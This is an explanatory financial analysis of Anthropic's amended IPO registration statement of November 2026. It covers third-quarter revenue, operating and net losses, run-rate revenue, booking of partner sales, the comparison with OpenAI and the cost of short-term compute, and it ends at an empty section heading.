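# Anthropic's amended IPO filing of November 2026: third-quarter revenue, losses, compute commitments and safety disclosures

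## What Anthropic filed, and how to read the figures

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. Seven people founded it in 2021, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. As a private company it published few financial figures. In the autumn of 2026 it prepared an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, and US law required it to disclose its accounts. It published a first set on 26 October 2026 and an amended set on 2 November, which added results for July to September. Revenue in those three months was $16,956 million, about twelve times that of the same months of 2025, but the company still made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also contracted to make future payments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute, meaning the chips, servers, data centres and power needed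 to train and run its models.

These figures come from a registration statement on Form S-1, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, before it sells shares to the public. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, lists the risks and sets out the accounts and the terms of the sale. SEC staff comment on the document, the company answers or updates it with amendments, and nobody may sell a share until the SEC declares the registration statement effective. Even then, the SEC does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The threat of lawsuits is the stronger check, because investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks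 that sell the shares over a material misstatement.

The cover also sets out an unusual structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Public buyers get Class A shares with one vote each, but they cannot vote the management out, because the co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board.

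### From confidential draft to first trading day

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, with neither a price nor a number of shares. This route lets SEC staff review a company's accounts before competitors and customers see them. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide from the AI software firm AllMind, Anthropic must publish the registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its roadshow, the round of meetings where it pitches the shares to investors.

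A version of the prospectus leaked in late September. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the roadshow opened on 10 November.

The October version contained accounts only up to 30 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put the half-year's net loss of $80.7 billion in the headline. The third quarter had ended 26 days before that filing, and some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding the results. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thought in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that 26 days was too short to prepare statements to the standard of an S-1, and expected the results in the next amendment. They arrived a week later, more than two weeks before anyone could buy a share, so the accusation now has little support. The amendment gave revenue of $16,956 million and an adjusted operating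 margin of 15%, somewhat better than the Bloomberg figures of $16.8 billion and 11% that Mowshowitz had cited.

Anthropic filed another amendment on 10 November. It set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026) reported. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic (2026) announced a final price of $83. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. The sale closed on 20 November, and Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds at about $93.5 billion.

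### What the November amendment added and left blank

A first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts. Anthropic's updated the accounts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the most detailed press account of the changes. Anthropic replaced the half-year statements with accounts for the nine months to 30 September, added a seventh quarter to its quarterly tables and rewrote management's commentary to reflect the new quarter. Because the company reviewed later events up to 2 November, the document also describes deals made in October. The customer counts for 30 September had already appeared in the first version.

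The amendment also filled in a total that the October version had left blank, $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments. These are future payments under signed contracts, not money already spent or debt due today. In the week when the total was missing, readers made their own estimates. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) quotes Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures, who put computing commitments at $637 billion. Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's total includes contracts signed after 30 September as well as before, and the commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion between the two versions. October and November figures for the same item can therefore differ without either being wrong, so any figure from the filing should be read with the date of its version.

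Anthropic also added new language on risk, warning in the amendment that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The policy is the company's framework for tying safety measures to the capabilities its models reach.

The filing left three figures blank: the price range, the number of shares and the run-rate revenue as of 31 October. Companies normally set the first two just before the roadshow. The missing run-rate mattered more to readers who wanted to know whether growth had picked up again after September.

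The nine-month accounts are unaudited, meaning that no outside accounting firm has tested the books and signed an opinion on them. US rules require an audit for the annual accounts in a prospectus but not for interim accounts. The same accounting standards and legal liability apply to both. An auditor may still ask for changes at the end of the year, most likely to figures that management has to estimate. Revenue involves fairly little estimation, but valuing a loan that converts into the shares of a company with no market price involves much more, and an item of that kind dominates the net loss.

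### One quarter, three results

Anthropic reported three measures of its third-quarter result: a profit of $2.5 billion, a loss of $567 million and a loss of $23.3 billion. All three are correct, but they include different costs.

Revenue is what a company earned from its customers in a period under accounting rules, whether or not the cash has arrived. Operating income or loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion from $10.6 billion a quarter earlier. Revenue was $16,956 million, which resulted in the operating loss of $567 million.

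Adjusted operating income is Anthropic's own measure, which accounting standards do not define. It is the operating result with share-based pay and non-cash charitable charges added back. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives it as $2,463 million, so the amount added back must be $3,030 million. A programme that matches employees' donations accounts for $2.0 billion of this, and most or all of the remaining $1.0 billion (approximately) is share-based pay.

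Net loss is the last line of the accounts, after every item. The largest by far was an expense of $21,936 million for changes in the fair value (the estimated current market value) of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on set terms. When the shares become more valuable, so does the lender's claim, and the company records the increase as an expense although it has paid nobody. Everything else below the operating line, such as interest and tax, must come to a net cost of $788 million. In millions of dollars, the whole path runs:

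2,463 − 3,030 = −567

−567 − 21,936 − 788 = −23,291

The 3,030 and the 788 are derived by subtraction; the other figures are Anthropic's.

The operating result is the best of the three figures for judging the business itself. The net loss makes the business look worse than it is, because it mostly reflects a rise in Anthropic's valuation. The adjusted figure is too favorable because it excludes share-based pay. That pay uses no cash, but each new share reduces existing shareholders' part of the company, and a firm that stopped paying staff in shares would have to find the money elsewhere. The adjusted figure still includes the $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute, which is capacity bought under short commitments at a high price and the first cause Anthropic names for its operating loss.

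Whether Anthropic's operating results improved or worsened between the second and third quarters depends on the measure. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that adjusted operating income rose by about $300 million. The operating result fell by $1,541 million over the same period. The two measures moved in opposite directions because the costs excluded from the adjusted measure grew from roughly $1.2 billion to $3.0 billion.

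This explains why careful readers disagreed on whether Anthropic makes money. Mowshowitz wrote that "Anthropic is profitable", citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) called profit "still elusive". Cash flow counts money as it comes in and goes out, so it excludes the revaluation of the notes and share-based pay. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the same half-year.

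### The quarters side by side

The table gives revenue, operating result and net result in millions of dollars. A dagger (†) marks a derived figure.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | loss | −12,138 |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | −1,667† | – |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | +974 | – |
| First half of 2026 | 16,286 | −693 | −80,748 |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | −567 | −23,291 |
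| Nine months of 2026 | 33,242 | −1,260† | −104,039† |

Rijo reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year and an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter, which implies an operating loss of $1,667 million in the first. Rijo gives only a half-year total for net loss, so neither quarter has its own entry. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) implies a loss for the third quarter of 2025 but doesn't give the amount. It describes the second quarter of 2026 as the company's only profitable one in seven.

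MarketWatch also reports a nine-month operating loss of $1.26 billion. Subtracting the half-year loss of $693 million leaves $567 million for the third quarter, so Deutscher's figure of $536 million is a mistake.

The quarterly operating results look more like those of a business near break-even than one moving from profit into loss. The third-quarter loss was 3% of revenue, compared with a derived figure of 35% in the first quarter. One profitable quarter between two losses is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

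The table omits run-rate revenue because it is not a result but a recent period's sales scaled up to a year. The run-rate of more than $65 billion that Anthropic reported for July annualises current sales, as Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, notes in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic left the figure for the end of October blank; the research firm Sacra estimates it at $80 billion. Recognised revenue for the twelve months to 30 September was about $35.3 billion, calculated from Sacra's figures for 2025 and 2026. The run-rates are much higher because sales are growing so fast that the latest month is far larger than the average month of the past year. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $67.8 billion, which falls between the July and October run-rates, as expected if both are about right. But a run-rate holds only if customers keep buying at the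 current pace, and many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, with no multi-year commitment.

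## Revenue: from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year

Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was $16,956 million, against $1,382 million in the same months of 2025. The new figure is 12.3 times the old one. The growth rate, which leaves out the amount the company started with, is 1,127%:

16,956 ÷ 1,382 = 12.27

(16,956 − 1,382) ÷ 1,382 = 11.27, or 1,127%

Press accounts variously say that revenue grew eleven, twelve or thirteen times. Third-quarter revenue grew by 1,127%, which makes it a little over twelve times its level a year earlier. Eleven comes from misreading that growth rate as a multiple. Thirteen comes from the first nine months of 2026, when revenue was $33,242 million against $2,545 million a year earlier, growth of 1,206%, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions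 in compute*, gave growth of 1,300%, or fourteen times, because in October Anthropic had published only its half-year accounts.

The $16.8 billion reported in some October articles is a preliminary figure that Anthropic gave to prospective investors on 14 October. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that this was 45% more than in the previous quarter. The final increase was 47%.

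### Growth from quarter to quarter

A comparison with the previous year combines four very different quarters, so the table shows revenue for each one, in millions of dollars. The 2026 figures come from the filing, and the $787 million for the second quarter of 2025 comes from Morningstar's interview with Harrison Rolfes. A dagger (†) marks revenue calculated by subtraction from the totals for nine months and for the full year of 2025 ($4,585 million).

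| Quarter | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 376† | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 787 | 411 | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,382 | 595 | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | 2,040† | 658 | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | 4,731 | 2,691 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | 11,555 | 6,824 | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | 16,956 | 5,401 | 47% |

Quarterly revenue grew about 12.3-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It grew by a factor of 1.48 in the fourth quarter of 2025, then by 2.32, 2.44 and 1.47 in the first three quarters of 2026. Most of the increase came between January and June. The growth rate fell by two thirds in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%.

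The dollar increase in revenue also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the drop in percentage growth isn't only the normal effect of a company getting bigger. Blodget (2026) pointed this out in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, using the preliminary figures. Some attendees left the investor meeting thinking that Anthropic would have to restrain its target valuation, Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*.

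The slowdown may not last, since quarterly growth also fell to 48% at the end of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in the table. Year-over-year growth will be a poor warning signal for a while. If revenue rises by 47% again in the fourth quarter of 2026, it will still be about twelve times the year-earlier figure, because growth was about as slow in the fourth quarter of 2025. After another quarter of 47% growth, the multiple would fall below eight.

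### What the run-rates add

During 2026 Anthropic announced run-rate revenue more often than it published accounts. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, lists announced figures of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in early April and more than $47 billion in May. The July figure was more than $65 billion.

Another post by Willison (2026) quotes the formula, which a Reuters columnist obtained from an unnamed source. Anthropic multiplies usage-based sales from the last 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the two. For example, $4.0 billion of usage in 28 days and $1.1 billion of monthly subscriptions (made-up but realistic figures) would give $52.0 billion + $13.2 billion = $65.2 billion.

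These announcements match the accounts well. Four times second-quarter revenue is $46.2 billion, and the run-rate passed $47 billion in May, the middle month of that quarter. Four times fourth-quarter 2025 revenue is $8.2 billion, a little under the $9 billion Anthropic gave for the end of the year.

Because the two series agree, they can be combined to estimate monthly sales within the third quarter. A run-rate of $65 billion at the end of July means sales of roughly $5.5 billion that month. That leaves about $11.4 billion for August and September, or $5.7 billion a month, which is consistent with Blodget's reading that sales barely grew from July to September. If sales had stayed at July's level for the whole quarter, revenue would have been about $16.3 billion, already 41% more than in the second quarter. Anthropic had therefore achieved nearly all of the reported 47% growth by July. The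 run-rate is rounded, so this calculation can't give a precise monthly growth rate, but growth slowed more sharply than the quarterly figure suggests.

### Who pays, and for what

Most of the revenue comes from usage charges. Anthropic bills by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one, and charges more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Sacra lists prices of $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Opus 5.5, $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5, and $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Suppose a software company uses an agent, a program that works through a task on its own, to fix a bug in its code. If the agent reads five million tokens and writes 200,000 with Opus 5.5, the job costs $24 at list price, less any discount for text it reads repeatedly. A customer's bill can multiply as it delegates more and longer tasks, even if it adds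 no users, which is how revenue could more than double in three months.

Usage charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Individual plans cost $20 to $200 a month, and seats in a company team cost $20 to $125. Kahn treats usage-based revenue as money from businesses and subscription revenue as money from individuals. This is only roughly right, since companies also buy seats by subscription and individuals can pay for use beyond their plan. Kahn puts usage-based revenue for the first half of the year at $13.1 billion, which leaves about $13.2 billion for the third quarter.

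Coding is the best-known use of Claude. Claude Code, an agent that edits and tests software, had annualised revenue of about $2.5 billion in February, more than $6 billion at the end of March and more than $14 billion in June, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The March figure was about a fifth of Anthropic's total run-rate at the time. Anthropic depends on programmers more than that share suggests, because other companies also build coding tools on Claude and pay for the tokens.

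Anthropic reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September. More than 1,900 of them brought in over $1 million, and about 250 of those over $10 million, which leaves roughly 10,000 between $100,000 and $1 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, notes that the count includes "prosumers", individuals who buy on a professional scale, as well as companies. Because the threshold covers a whole year's spending, a customer that spent $100,000 and left in August still counts.

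The 11,900 larger customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, an average of around $230 each, which is close to the price of a year's basic subscription.

Customer concentration is high but falling. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10%, though the five largest together made up about 25%, or $8.3 billion, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. Their share in the third quarter was 21%. A decline like this is usually good news because it makes a company less dependent on its largest customers, but it could also mean that some of them have started to move their work elsewhere.

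### A retention rate of 900%

Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this measure by dividing what their customers from a year ago pay now by what those customers paid then, counting any who have left as zero. A result above 100% means those customers as a group spend more than they did a year ago. Established software companies are generally pleased with 120%.

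If Anthropic's figure compares the third quarter with the same quarter of 2025, customers from a year earlier paid about nine times $1,382 million, or $12.4 billion, and newer customers paid the remaining $4.5 billion. Almost three-quarters of revenue would then come from earlier customers who expanded their use. This is an estimate, because companies differ in which periods and customers they include.

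Net revenue retention can be high even when many customers leave and few spend more. Suppose ten customers each paid $100,000 last year. This year three have left, six pay the same, and one pays $8.4 million. Total spending has risen from $1 million to $9 million, so net revenue retention is 900%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's customers are this lopsided, but the percentage alone can't rule it out. Gross retention, which counts losses and ignores increases, would reveal departures like these.

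It is also of little use for judging the slowdown, because the comparison starts from a time when many businesses had only begun to experiment with Claude. A customer that spent ten times as much in June as a year before and then cut back in August would still push the average up. Signed contracts are a firmer guide to future revenue, but at the end of September they covered only $13.8 billion, less than Anthropic's revenue in the quarter that had just ended.

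### Sales through Amazon and Google

Many businesses buy Claude through the cloud service where they already rent computers, rather than directly from Anthropic. The cloud service adds the charge to their existing bill and keeps a share. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises what Reuters found about these sales in the confidential draft of the prospectus. Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, or 47% of revenue, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that the two kept about $351 million, or 16 cents of each dollar of those sales.

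A company can book such sales gross or net. Anthropic books them gross. When a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 marketing expense. Under net booking, it would record $84 of revenue and no expense. The choice doesn't change profit, but it affects revenue, growth comparisons with other companies, and any ratio that includes revenue.

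Under accounting standards, a seller books revenue gross if it is the principal in the transaction, meaning that it controls the service until the customer receives it, and net if it only arranges a sale for somebody else. Anthropic defends gross reporting on the grounds that it sets the prices and delivers the service. OpenAI, its main rival, has told investors and staff that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* described the headline figures as inflated relative to companies that report net.

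Net booking would lower 2025 revenue of $4,585 million by $351 million, or 7.7%. "Billions" is therefore wrong for 2025, but about right for a run-rate, since 7.7% of the $47 billion announced in May is $3.6 billion a year. If partners had the same share of sales and kept the same cut in the third quarter of 2026, net booking would reduce that quarter's revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.7 billion and hardly change the growth rate. Anthropic's treatment also went through the audit of its 2025 accounts, so the objection is better understood as a warning about comparisons than as an accusation of bad accounting.

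### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a private company, and its public figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that revenue grew nearly 50% from the previous quarter. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from a Chinese news site that draws on Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*, puts second-quarter revenue at about $6.7 billion and third-quarter revenue at 2.6 times the year-earlier level. That implies about $3.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's.

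Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of the revenue from some of its sales channels. At the $15.7 billion estimated above, Anthropic's revenue would still be more than one and a half times OpenAI's. Adding what OpenAI's partners keep to OpenAI's revenue would also narrow the gap, but OpenAI does not have to publish that amount.

Anthropic and OpenAI both grew by nearly half in the third quarter, so Anthropic's share of their combined revenue stayed at about 63%. Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144%, while The Information described OpenAI as rebounding from a period of slower growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's growth to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

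OpenAI's gains came largely from business customers, Anthropic's market. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's business revenue doubled over the quarter and reached about half of its total revenue. That would be a rise from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion, or three quarters of OpenAI's total increase. OpenAI spent heavily on this expansion and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter.

### Why growth slowed

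Lower prices are the only cause of the slower growth for which Anthropic gives an amount. According to the amended filing, as quoted by Nolan, "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so everything else, mainly higher use, must have added about $6.0 billion. Without the reductions, and with the same use, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%, so lower prices account for only about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth fell.

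The $600 million isn't simply lost, because cheaper tokens make more tasks worth delegating, and the lower prices probably caused some of the added use. Anthropic has also been offering large customers lower rates in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, Kahn reports, and the revenue under signed contracts rose by $3.0 billion during the quarter.

Anthropic also limited revenue connected with distillation, according to 虎嗅网's *AI交易，增速开始不及预期* (2026). Distillation means training one AI model on another's output, which rivals can use to copy Claude's abilities cheaply. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. If shutting out such customers had lost it as much as 7% of third-quarter revenue, or $1.2 billion, adding that back along with the price reductions would give growth of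 62%, so most of the slowdown needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough compute to meet demand. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute suggests this, since a business with idle machines doesn't rent more at a high price. But the same purchases show that capacity was available to a company willing to pay. Sacra's ratios of revenue to compute expense imply that spending on compute and infrastructure rose by nearly 80% in the quarter, far more than revenue. Part of that increase came from higher prices, and part of the capacity went into developing new models, so it is unclear how much more Anthropic could have served to customers. The price cuts also count against this explanation, because a company that can't meet demand has little reason to lower its prices, unless its new models need so much less compute that each machine can serve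 more customers.

The other possible explanation is weaker demand for Claude, mostly because rivals improved. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with others in practical quality. Users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable raised concerns about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. 虎嗅网 adds that Meta and Microsoft, both important customers, began using more of their own AI tools, and that Chinese developers competed with low prices.

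Measurements from August are consistent with this account. According to 虎嗅网, the tracking firm TickerTrends found that Claude Code grew by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while OpenAI's rival product, Codex, grew by 20.8%. Sacra cites the contract-review company Spellbook, which moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. One customer's move proves little, but it shows how easily a buyer can switch. The summer alone is a weak explanation, because it should have slowed OpenAI too.

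Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in charts*, found that more than 80% of current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Part of this is existing customers moving to the newest version, but it is also consistent with a business whose sales jump when it releases a model people prefer and level off when a competitor releases one.

Competition is the better-supported explanation. It accounts for the falling prices and for the timing, since Anthropic's sales were nearly flat in August and September while OpenAI's business revenue doubled. A shortage of compute may have contributed indirectly, because it forces a company to limit customers' usage, and customers who hit limits try other products.

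Anthropic could settle the matter with data that outsiders lack. If the servers that handle customer requests were full in August and September, and it was rejecting or delaying requests, supply was the limit. Spare capacity in those months would suggest that demand was. Monthly spending by its largest customers would show whether they had cut back or just stopped increasing their spending. It would also help to know what happened when Anthropic added capacity without releasing a new model, or released a new model without adding capacity.

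The autumn figures suggest a recovery but don't show what caused it. Sacra estimated a run-rate of $80 billion at the end of October, compared with an annualised average of just under $70 billion for August and September. Possible causes include the compute Anthropic was adding during those months and the release of Fable 5.1, which was still in development in late August and on sale by November. Reuters quoted an investor at the October meeting as saying that Anthropic expected a run-rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. Reaching that from Sacra's estimate would require growth of about 17% a month in November and December, several times the pace of late summer. Anthropic was more guarded in the prospectus: "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

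## The $567 million operating loss and the cost of short-term compute

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5,401 million from the second quarter to the third, but its operating expenses rose by $6,942 million. The difference of $1,541 million turned an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million.

The table breaks the change down in millions of dollars. Third-quarter compute comes from Sacra, and the personnel figures come from *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). A dagger (†) marks a derived figure. The derived figure for second-quarter compute is revenue divided by 2.08, Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute expense.

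| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 | +5,401 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 5,550† | 9,863 | about +4,310† |
| Personnel | 1,857 | 1,711 | −146 |
| Everything else | about 3,170† | 5,949† | about +2,780† |
| Total operating expenses | 10,581† | 17,523† | +6,942 |
| Operating result | +974 | −567 | −1,541 |

Compute made up 62% of the increase in expenses. Personnel expense fell slightly because some option awards had fully vested and had no remaining cost to record. A $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations accounts for most of the rise in the remaining expenses. This charge can't be part of personnel expense because it is larger than that whole line. Amazon's and Google's cut of the sales they handle, which Anthropic books as a marketing cost, probably accounts for another $0.4 billion of the rise, if it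 stayed at the 2025 level of 7.7% of revenue.

Anthropic attributes the loss "primarily" to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and the $2.0 billion donation charge. The donation charge is the more direct cause of the swing into loss, although Anthropic and most press accounts list the compute first. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the extra compute by $1.1 billion, and without the donation charge Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, more than in the second quarter.

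Compute expense kept profit from growing along with sales. Each additional dollar of revenue came with about 32 cents of additional compute expense in the second quarter and about 80 cents in the third. At the second-quarter rate, the third-quarter result would have been $2.6 billion better.

The loss surprised some outsiders. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, by Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast a profit of more than $1 billion for the quarter, roughly what Anthropic would have made without the donation charge. Anthropic had warned, when it projected its first operating profit for the second quarter, that spending on data centres could push later quarters back into loss, according to Futurum Group.

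### Reading the $5.0 billion correctly

The $5.0 billion was Anthropic's whole bill for short-term capacity, about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute expense. Deutscher writes that Anthropic took a $5 billion charge because it had to buy hardware at a premium, and AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) also calls the amount a charge. That word wrongly suggests a one-off penalty, or that the $5.0 billion was only the extra cost of buying late. If it were only the extra cost, all of Anthropic's compute would have cost less than $4.9 billion at long-term prices, which is below the second quarter's bill even though revenue was 47% higher.

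*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) wrongly attributes the $23.3 billion net loss largely to computing costs. Compute is an operating expense, and the operating loss was only $567 million. Nearly all of the rest of the net loss comes from revaluing convertible notes.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it overpaid. It says only that the short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". The range of possible answers is easy to calculate, though. Suppose short-term compute costs *p* times the long-term price. The same capacity would then have cost 5.0/*p* billion dollars under long-term contracts, so the excess in billions is:

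5.0 × (1 − 1/*p*)

At a premium of 50%, *p* is 1.5. The capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts, and the excess is $1.7 billion. The table compares several possible premiums with changes in Anthropic's results.

| Premium | Excess cost | Roughly equal to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | $0.6 billion | the entire operating loss |
| 18% | $0.8 billion | the fall in adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15% |
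| 45% | $1.6 billion | the swing from profit to loss |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | the rise in compute from 48% to 58% of revenue |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | the quarter's adjusted operating income |

A premium of 13%, which few people would call significant, is enough to account for the operating loss. This makes Anthropic's explanation plausible, but it's a weak test because the loss was small compared with $17.5 billion of expenses, and cutting any 3.2% of them would have removed it. The last two rows are more informative. The premium would have to be around 50% for Anthropic to have used its compute as efficiently as in the second quarter and only paid more for it. If the premium was lower, Anthropic must also have needed more compute for each dollar of revenue.

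### Why capacity costs more at short notice

Deutscher reports that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A contract signed that far ahead gives a supplier time to order chips, secure electricity and finish a building. The supplier can also borrow cheaply, because the lender knows when the lease payments will arrive. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives an example. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, to be repaid from Anthropic's five-year lease. They accepted 5.75% interest on the largest, well-protected part of the debt, but wanted 8.5% on the part that would absorb losses first.

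A simplified example, in which every figure except the two interest rates is invented, shows how much a long commitment can lower the price of compute. A supplier borrows $10 billion for machines and repays it in equal monthly instalments over five years. If a tenant signs for all five years, the supplier can borrow at 5.75% and charge the $192 million instalment plus running costs and a profit. If the tenant can leave at any time, the lender asks for 8.5%, which raises the instalment to $205 million. The supplier also expects the machines to stand idle a fifth of the time between tenants, so it has to collect $256 million for each month they are rented, 33% more than under the five-year contract. The true premium could be higher, because chips lose value as better ones appear and a supplier will want to recover its money while they are new.

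Scarcity can raise the price further. Nobody can build a data centre in a few weeks, so a buyer in a hurry has to compete with other AI companies for existing machines. The price then depends on what the next-highest bidder would pay, which may be far above the cost of building. If suppliers build too much, however, short-term capacity can become cheaper than capacity under old contracts, and a company with long commitments keeps paying the higher price. Anthropic's use of "currently" leaves open the possibility of such a reversal.

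### Why Anthropic was short of compute

Demand was higher than Anthropic had expected when it booked compute. At its usual lead time, it would have had to book capacity for the third quarter of 2026 between January and September 2025. Its revenue was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $1,382 million in the third. To book the right amount, it would have had to predict that quarterly revenue would grow 45-fold from the first of those quarters, or 12-fold from the third, and lenders and suppliers would have had to believe the prediction.

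Ordering much more compute as a precaution would have been dangerous. Anthropic warns in the filing that its revenue depends mostly on usage and that "much of it is not subject to long-term contractual commitments" (quoted by Rubio-Licht). Its customers can leave while its own bills stay fixed, which Kahn sees as the main threat to its margins if demand slows. TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026) argues that any company that has signed for capacity must fill it, sell it below cost or absorb the loss.

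Given this risk, a company that plans well will still run short fairly often. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $1.00 when booked ahead and $1.50 at short notice. Booking an extra unit costs $1.00 whatever happens and saves $1.50 if the company needs it, so it makes sense only if the chance of needing it is greater than 1.00/1.50, or two in three. The company should therefore stop booking once the chance that it will have to buy more later falls to two in three. In general the threshold is 1/*p*, where *p* is the short-notice price divided by the advance price, so a smaller premium means booking less. Anthropic has a reason to book more than this, because it can use idle machines for research. Even so, a large bill for short-term compute isn't in itself evidence of bad planning.

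The timing is harder to defend. Sales barely grew after July, so demand was high relative to the 2025 forecasts but not to those made in spring 2026, when revenue was more than doubling every quarter. If Anthropic signed short-term contracts that spring expecting this growth to continue, some of the expensive capacity arrived just as sales levelled off. Anthropic hasn't published the contract dates, which would show whether this happened.

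### The SpaceX contract

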